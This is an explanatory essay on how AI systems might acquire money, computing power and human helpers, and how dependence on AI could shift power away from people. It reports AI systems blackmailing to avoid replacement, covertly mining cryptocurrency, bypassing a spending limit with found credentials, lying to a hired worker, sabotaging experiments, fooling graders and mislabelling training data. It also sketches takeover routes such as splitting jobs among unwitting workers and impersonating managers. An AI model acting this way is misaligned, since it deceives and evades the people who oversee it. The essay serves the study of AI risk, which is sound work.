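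Yonathan Arbel (2026) and his co-authors would rather hold AI to account through company law, by creating companies that AI systems run but humans own. They expect the systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because these companies would control the computing power that AI systems need. Each company would then behave as a single agent that fines and lawsuits could influence. This could help with ordinary misconduct. But fines would do little to deter a system that expects to overthrow the courts, and the plan would put AI systems with shared goals in charge of property.

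### What AI-run businesses have done

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried the idea in Project Vend. For about a month in early 2025, an agent named Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs handled the stock.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods but lost money, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 1 April it repeatedly claimed that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer.

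Andon Labs had found similar problems in Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more on average than a human tester, but every model failed in some runs. In one, the agent concluded that it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

The second phase of Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better records and added a second agent as its chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The sums stayed small, and AllMind AI's *Project Vend* reports that at one point in the third quarter the shops had taken $2,649 towards a target of $15,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate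 the agent and that it still made legal errors.

These shops had friendly customers and staff who wanted the experiment to work. A business that depended on secrecy would face people trying much harder to cheat it, and it could not ask its developer for help. But the shops went from losses to profits in less than a year, mostly through newer models and ordinary business software. The models are also now well out of date, so the trials are better evidence of typical mistakes than of what current agents could earn.

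### Agents that took computing power

An agent with access to chips can also use them to earn money directly by mining cryptocurrency. Miners do calculations that help maintain a currency's records and receive new coins in return.

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described such a case in *Let It Flow*, its technical report on an AI agent called ROME. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. Without being instructed to, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

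The case became widely known in March 2026. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) presents it as part of a pattern of AI systems turning against people, though he concedes that nobody knows why the agent started mining. Mining gives an agent money to spend only if it controls the account that receives the coins, and the researchers did not report that this agent did. The case therefore shows that an agent can start a money-making activity without instructions, but not that this agent had any plan for the money.

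*RSIGym* (2026) describes a smaller incident, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 got around a spending limit. During an experiment, the agent found login credentials that gave it access to other AI models outside its research budget. It checked its balance before and after each request and saw that the requests cost it nothing. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth six cents.

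### Paying people to act

Software can make up for its lack of a body by hiring people. The best-known early example comes from tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in March 2023. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested the site and operated the browser, so the test is better evidence that the model was willing to deceive than that it could hire anyone unaided.

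Agents no longer need that help. On RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, an agent can search for people by skill, location and price, post a task and pay when it is complete. Workers submit proof, such as photographs, and can receive payment in cryptocurrency. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 people signed up by July.

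Real use appears to have been much smaller, at least at first. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. About 70 agents were connected to the site. One task, offering $40 to collect a parcel from a post office, attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. heise online's *Rent a human* found that people as well as agents were posting tasks, some of them nonsense. The founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user.

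The marketplace still matters because an agent that can hire through a website avoids much of the trouble of finding helpers for a crime. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a 2026 study of RentAHuman, notes that criminals have usually had to find them through personal contacts, encrypted messages or hidden forums. These methods are slow and hard to automate.

An AI agent can also divide a job so that no worker sees its purpose. To set up a hidden server room, an agent could pay one person to rent a unit, an electrician to increase the power supply, a courier to deliver the machines and a technician to connect them. Each would do ordinary work for an ordinary fee. The paid operatives in *Daemon* often work in a similar way. An agent could also use persuasion or threats to get people to help.

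Dividing the work creates problems for the agent, which has to check every part from photographs and messages. One missing delivery can hold up everything else. The operator of a marketplace can see that the same account ordered all the jobs. Some tasks are also hard to disguise, because a laboratory worker would know that a pathogen was dangerous whatever the client said about it.

### What the earnings would buy

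Suppose that agents rent the 13 H100s needed to hold a model with a trillion weights. *Athanor* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research, uses a median rental price of $3.49 an hour for a data-centre chip. If H100s cost the same, the bill is

13 × $3.49 ≈ $45 an hour, or about $1,090 a day.

The $2,649 that Project Vend's shops had taken in would pay for 58 hours of rent, even if all of it were profit. A $1 million ransom would pay for two and a half years. The money for one day's rent could instead pay for 27 errands at $40 each.

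If the rented chips could serve 20 agents at once, each agent would need to earn only $2.27 an hour to cover the rent. Anything above that could pay for more chips and more copies, so the population could grow even on wages that are very poor by human standards, provided that the agents found enough customers. But lawful AI companies would be selling similar work at similar prices, so crime might appeal to agents that could not find buyers.

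These sums would keep a group of agents running, but a takeover would cost far more. At the same price, a million chips would cost about $84 million a day.

### Banks, identity checks and police

Bayern's argument concerns whether a company with no humans can legally exist, but a company also needs others to do business with it. American banks generally have to identify at least one person who controls a company before they open an account for it, so a valid LLC with no humans could still be refused an account.

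Services that sell company formation to AI agents still involve a human. One such service, Naïve, requires every founder to verify their identity. Another, Meow, lets an agent guide its human operator through forming an LLC and opening a bank account (Crawford, 2026, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*). The developer of an agent called Manfred claims that it formed an LLC and opened an account by itself in May 2026. But the tax form it filed normally has to name a responsible individual, so a person was probably listed as responsible for the company.

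An agent could pay someone to hold a bank account for it. Criminals have long used such nominees, and the nominee need not know that the client is software. But a nominee can empty the account or go to the police, and the agent can't easily enforce their agreement without revealing more about itself. Using cryptocurrency would avoid the bank, but many cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, and the exchanges that convert them into dollars usually check identities too.

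These barriers can be useful without stopping every payment, because they make it hard to move large sums without attracting attention, and agents gain little from money they cannot spend on chips or labour. The barriers' record against human criminals suggests that they would catch some agents and miss others. A few thousand dollars a day, enough for a small group of agents, could easily go unnoticed among ordinary payments. The billions that a takeover might need would pass through banks, suppliers and tax offices that have good reason to ask where the money came from.

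The checks are much weaker when a legitimate company lets its AI agents spend money. The bank has already verified the company, the suppliers know it, and large payments are normal. A misaligned agent would not need a secret LLC or a stolen identity, and its purchases might look suspicious only to someone who knew what the company was supposed to be buying.

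## Why people might obey, assist or protect an AI system

An AI that pays for all the help it gets needs a steady income and leaves a trail of payments. Unpaid help would avoid both problems. People might give it because the AI has persuaded or threatened them, because they are fond of it, because they believe it is a legitimate authority, or because acting on its output is part of their job.

### Persuasion

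To persuade people, an AI first has to get them to talk and keep their attention. Once it has, it can now persuade them better than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

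| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at telling when their partner had made things up.

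In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The AI's effect in the policy conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

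In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in all these studies, researchers had recruited people to take part in a persuasive exchange, whereas a misaligned assistant would more likely have to slip its arguments into conversations about something else.

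In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot, to test whether it could covertly change their political views. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

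Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as users who gave it the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

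Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained, and a model trained to persuade might do better. Their result still makes it unlikely that an AI could quietly win over a whole population through everyday conversations. A takeover might not require that, because an AI could choose a few people and talk to them openly, under a false name if necessary.

### Threats

To coerce someone, an AI must find something the person fears and make its threat believable. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would try this. In its best-known scenario, a model working at a fictional company learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the replacement was called off. Software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that, in tests of 16 models, models from every developer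 sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

The scenarios left the models few alternatives. Because the victims were fictional, the tests measured whether a model would make a threat, but not whether a real person would give in to it.

Later Claude models behave much better in these tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI character might. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate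 fell to about 3 per cent.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. But a perfect score on one test can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, yet it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models such as Opus 4.5.

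*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new failures by AI models in simulated workplaces. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In another simulation, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. Some models also coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these results are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

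An AI agent has also tried to coerce a real person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the plotting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to make him reverse the decision. Shambaugh went public and lost a great deal of privacy as a result, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

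Shambaugh had done nothing he needed to hide, but someone with a damaging secret might have given in. An AI might get a password or a signature through blackmail, but it would then have to keep watching the person who supplied it, because blackmail gives victims a strong reason to want the blackmailer gone.

### Attachment

People who are fond of an AI may defend it without being threatened or persuaded. The AI only has to be good company and stay recognisably the same from day to day.

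When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026, despite a renewed campaign to keep it.

These defenders became attached to GPT-4o through ordinary use, so it did not need a plan to gain their support. Their campaign protected the model in a small way by delaying its removal. But they used lawful and public methods, and the decision remained with OpenAI. Users devoted to a particular model may also have no loyalty to its successor.

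Attachment also doesn't always stop people from switching a machine off. In an experiment described in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, people hesitated to switch off a robot, especially if it would lose its memory or personality, but every participant eventually did. An AI that depended on affection would be safer if people attached to it could delay a shutdown by voting or protesting than if one of them had to disobey an order to switch it off.

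### Obedience to an apparent authority

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, but the volunteers did not know this. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum voltage. The proportion depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far away he was and whether other people urged the volunteer to disobey.

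In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Poland, with either a professor or a robot giving the orders. In each group of 20, 18 people pressed all ten shock buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. With groups this small, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The robot was also part of a university experiment, so participants may have been obeying the university.

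People seem less willing to obey a machine than a human when the work is boring. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that 63 per cent of participants obeyed a robot supervisor and 75 per cent obeyed a human one. Participants also worked more slowly and less well for the robot. In an earlier Canadian experiment, where the task was to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, 46 per cent obeyed the robot and 86 per cent obeyed the human. Across another four experiments with 1,701 people, participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human.

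Many of Milgram's volunteers may have obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. An average of 55 per cent gave the maximum shock in versions of the experiment where stopping required them to defy the experimenter directly, compared with only 11 per cent where it did not. An AI sending messages to a stranger has no physical presence to make refusal awkward, and the stranger can close the chat window.

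An AI would do better to make its orders appear to come from a person with authority than to issue them openly as a machine. It could imitate a manager's voice or send instructions through a company's usual system. The employee then carries out what looks like a normal order, without feeling any loyalty to an AI. The deception fails if the employee calls the manager back to check, or if the order is unusual enough to require a second person's signature.

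### Routine acceptance of automated decisions

People also follow computers when nobody is ordering them to. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In a 1999 flight-simulation study, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Science in Poland describes research on evacuating a burning building, in which most people followed a robot's directions to a dark room with no visible exit.

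People may approve a payment, a diagnosis or a software update proposed by an AI without checking it, mainly because the AI has been right often enough that checking seems a waste of time. An AI could exploit this habit by saving its few harmful outputs for moments when they mattered.

Lynch and colleagues show how such an output might arise. They asked AI models to grade records of another model refusing its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they stated in the prompt that developers would use records with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of cases. When they stated instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, the figure fell to 17 per cent.

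The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of. Stricter grading instructions also reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 per cent, largely because the model then usually declined to give a valid label. But a company that trained a model directly on the original labels would have let one model influence another's values without anyone deciding to allow it.

Routine acceptance covers only the decisions that people already leave to an AI system. A hospital clerk who approves every appointment the system suggests would still question an instruction to disconnect the building's power. Routine acceptance comes to cover more as organisations hand over more important decisions and lose the ability to work without AI.

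### When people supply the planning

If people will act on an AI's outputs, the AI may not need to plan or want anything. Carlsmith's case for AI risk concerns systems that combine advanced abilities with planning and an understanding of how power would help them, but a human could supply the planning and the understanding.

Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is extremely good at hacking, persuasion and analysis but has no aims of its own. Officials use it to break into foreign governments' computers and manipulate public debate. They choose the targets, decide when to hide and respond to setbacks, while the system does the skilled work. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no aims and relied on years of human planning. A much more versatile tool could help a small group disempower everyone else, which would be an existential catastrophe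 if permanent.

The officials and the system together have all three of Carlsmith's ingredients, so the danger still comes from a capable planner. But dividing the work between them affects how people can respond. Police can arrest the officials, and investigators can look for messages between them and the system. Each official can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

Another part of the argument, that this danger should arrive first, has held up less well. It depends on AI becoming very capable before it learns to plan, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were already assigning each other work and choosing targets without human direction. A group of officials who wanted to run a thousand operations would now probably leave much of the planning to AI as well.

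People can also get an AI system to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid more. They asked for more cheating when they did not have to tell the machine exactly what to do. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Someone who would not order a fraud might set an ambitious profit target and avoid asking how the software met it.

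As long as the officials in the intelligence agency can switch off their system, the result is a coup and not an AI takeover. But the person who planned it might die, as the programmer in *Daemon* does, while others keep following the system's instructions. If none of them can safely stop obeying, power has passed to the system, even though it has no desires.

### From a changed opinion to lasting loyalty

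Helping an AI take power would mean acting against one's own society, perhaps for years and at the risk of prison. None of the experiments tested anything close to this. Participants who changed a rating on a policy question or gave 21 pence to a children's charity lost almost nothing, and most of the effect on opinion disappeared within months.

AI may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but it found no sign that AI could strengthen those beliefs when instructed to. A recruiter for a dangerous cause needs to create both doubt and conviction. Doubt alone could still be useful to an AI, because a takeover requires far more people to stay passive than to help.

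The obedience experiments have a similar gap, since their participants spent a short time in a laboratory under supervision. *Shock Treatment*, a re-examination of Milgram's work, draws on historical research to argue that Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann believed in what they were doing and showed initiative, rather than merely following orders. If that is right, an AI seeking dependable helpers would need to give them a cause to believe in as well as orders.

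An AI might gain human support by joining a cause that already exists. People risk their lives for nations, parties and religions, and an AI that gave one side good advice could benefit from the loyalty its members feel to each other. This makes Kokotajlo's scenario, in which an AI advises one faction in a war between humans, more plausible than one in which large numbers of people knowingly serve a machine. But the AI's influence would last only while the faction trusted it and its aims did not openly conflict with theirs.

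### Defectors and well-placed helpers

Even committed followers change their minds, talk to friends or lose their nerve. Scientific American's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?* notes that repressive governments often provoke organised resistance that sometimes includes senior officials. An AI ruling through people would face the same problem, and many of its helpers might turn against it as soon as they learned that they were serving an AI.

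Secrecy becomes much harder as the number of helpers grows. If each of n helpers independently has a probability p of exposing the plan in a year, the chance that none does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a plan has a 2 per cent risk of revealing it within a year, a group of 10 has about an 82 per cent chance of keeping it secret for that year. The chance is 13 per cent for 100 people and practically zero for 1,000. Helpers who do not know about the plan can't reveal it, but they can still report a suspicious request.

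An AI might need only a few helpers if they are in the right places. One engineer could switch off a monitoring system, or one security manager could dismiss an alarm. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping a run in June 2026 did something similar by mistake, without any persuasion or threats.

An AI would have difficulty finding people who were both willing to help it and in a position to do so. Suppose it talked to 100 million people and one in a million became devoted enough to break the law for it. It would have 100 helpers, but probably very few with access to a data centre. If it started with people who had access, it would have far fewer people to choose from, and each failed approach could expose it. Those people may also have training in spotting manipulation, and colleagues who check their work.

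A few insiders could be enough to start a hidden deployment or keep it running for a while. Holding power over a country would take many more people, unless machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

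## How dependence on AI could transfer power without a seizure

AI systems would not need to recruit insiders if companies and governments openly gave them important work. Delegation alone does not take power away from people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still be able to overrule a system, replace it or reform the institution that uses it. They lose power permanently only when none of these options is still realistic.

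### How delegation becomes irreversible

Delegation can become irreversible in four steps.

1. AI does a job better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Competitors have to use it too.
3. People lose the skills and equipment they would need to do the job without it.
4. Switching it off becomes too costly.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives its author's own views, illustrates the second step with two investment firms that have equally good AI. One firm's staff study every trade the AI recommends before making it, while the other firm simply follows the recommendations. Once AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. According to the essay, people will likely connect the most capable AI to power grids, finance and the internet for the same reason. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would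 then probably be running much of this infrastructure already.

Competition can also make work too fast for people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" in which AI first writes emails, then supervises departments and finally runs supply chains that no person could manage. Each gain in speed creates work that only more AI can keep up with.

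The third step may begin before AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies and individuals will stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make automation more necessary.

The example that *Takeover Not Required* gives for the fourth step is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would cost 100 lives a week. But suppose the doctors have lost so much practice that they could now save only 60 without it. Removal would then cost 140 lives a week. If officials see a 1 per cent chance that the AI will cause a disaster, and want to switch it off for ten weeks to prevent this, the shutdown saves lives on average only if

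0.01 × deaths in the disaster > 10 × 140.

The disaster would have to kill more than 140,000 people to justify switching off one hospital's AI. That AI could hardly do so much harm, so the hospital would keep it. An AI that ran thousands of hospitals could do that much harm, but switching it off everywhere would also cause far more deaths than switching it off at one hospital.

A shutdown also needs many people to agree. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. *Takeover Not Required* concludes that "we can just shut it down" is not a real option for advanced AI. But reluctance to cut the power for a tribute is weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency. In early 2020, governments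 closed schools, borders and much of their economies within weeks to slow COVID-19, although no authority could order them all to do it. However, they were responding to deaths they could already see, and they kept the electricity and the internet on.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Many organisations can depend on one supplier. On 19 July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and crashed what Microsoft estimated to be about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines took days to recover.

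Nobody gained power from the outage, so it was not a takeover. The software had no goals and did not resist repair. Staff could see at once that their computers had crashed, and they still knew how to work without them. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand.

A fault shared by many AI agents could be much harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that similar agents can all make the same mistake with high confidence, so a failure looks like agreement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, which gives human organisations some protection. An organisation that replaces a hundred clerks with a hundred copies of one model loses that protection, even if each copy makes fewer mistakes than a clerk.

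### Targets that drift away from what people want

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error can teach an AI to reduce reported crime, for example, but reported crime also falls when the police suppress complaints. People will notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this correction to eventually become too complex for human reasoning, so people will give the task to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Profits and reported safety may keep rising while human intentions have less and less effect on what happens. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when they spent most of their effort trying to fool an automated grader.

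The second half of Christiano's essay describes AI systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. These systems would score well in training because being useful and appearing harmless are good ways to gain influence. They would cooperate for as long as people could recover from a betrayal. After that point, a war, natural disaster or cyber attack might set off a "correlated automation failure", in which a few systems stop behaving as intended and the disruption pushes others into conditions unlike those of their training, where they fail too. People would then be unable to get rid of the influence-seeking systems. The essay also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

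One reader objected that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The reader noted that all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same moment, but that this does not make it likely. Another replied that many military commanders in China's warlord era took power without close coordination. The central government was already very weak by then, which fits Christiano's view that the greatest danger comes during a crisis.

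### Competition that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a loss of control that does not require any AI to seek influence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines companies buying AI tools to help their managers and then letting the tools do the managing. Companies that don't do this fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, utilities and other industries begin to trade mainly with each other, until they can operate without anyone else. They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people large quantities of cheap goods.

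The low prices make it hard to bring a competition case against the companies, because such a case depends on showing harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

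Critch compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, the outcome is much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their customers to automated rivals. Correcting one company's AI would not change that outcome, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

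If the AI managers did what shareholders wanted, they would presumably warn the shareholders that the drinking water was running out. A board might have told its AI to act without consulting the board, because companies that skipped this step were faster. But for the story to end in extinction, boards and governments would all have to fail to agree on a limit they all wanted, even with AI to help them negotiate. A very rich economy could also keep people alive at little cost. The extinction is therefore much less convincing than the earlier stage, in which people can no longer direct the companies.

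### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People have some deliberate control over these systems, for instance through voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI does the work, employers have less need to pay people. People might still grow richer through welfare payments or shares while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a more extreme scenario, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

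Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it even if no humans believed it. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens.

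Using one system, such as the state, to repair another, such as the economy, may not help. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But its government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI removes that need too.

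This mechanism requires AI that can replace people in almost every important role, but not superintelligence. It also requires enough time for institutions to adopt that AI, which they probably would not have if AI stayed at human level only briefly.

### Harm that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. With an accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission of greenhouse gas does little damage by itself.

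Her main example is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. This thought experiment works only if societies fail to recover fully between shocks. It also ends in collapse without AI needing to hold power over anyone, which would be an existential catastrophe but not a takeover. Accumulated damage could still make a takeover easier, because a weakened government would find it harder to take back what it had delegated.

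### Needing AI as protection from AI

People can come to depend on AI out of fear as well as for profit. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may come to need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for people, and armies may need it against each other's AI, in which case no country could safely give up its AI alone.

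Cotra sees two dangers in this dependence. If the AI systems that defend two rival countries are misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. Or the systems might be perfectly obedient to the company that built them rather than to the governments they defend. If AI research accelerated enough, a lead of a few months could give one company AI that no other system could check. If that company were Anthropic, for example, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude" for protection from Claude.

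If the company's chief executive used that position to seize power, that would be a human coup. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Independent inspectors would have to check compliance with both rules. The rules would make it harder for one company to dominate a country, but would not reduce the country's dependence on AI.

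### Whether people would resist

In most of these scenarios, resistance is weak or comes too late. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that this makes gradual scenarios implausible. He focuses on the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

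Jedlička describes several social processes that could change the course of events.

- **Interpretation.** People react to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of losing work to AI could similarly change politics before AI has replaced many workers.
- **Organised conflict.** The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in the 1830s the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, in conflict with people who have lost work or freedom because of it.
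- **Different institutions.** The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and economies, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. Early decisions can also have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846. All this makes a uniform, worldwide loss of human power less likely.
- **Psychology.** Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will resist systems that seem to limit their freedom.

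He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists, so predicting a disaster might help prevent it.

Jedlička accepts that governments could suppress resistance and entrench the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also allows that AI could separately attempt to seize power. He does not specify when one social process would outweigh another, so his critique widens the range of possible futures without showing how likely each is.

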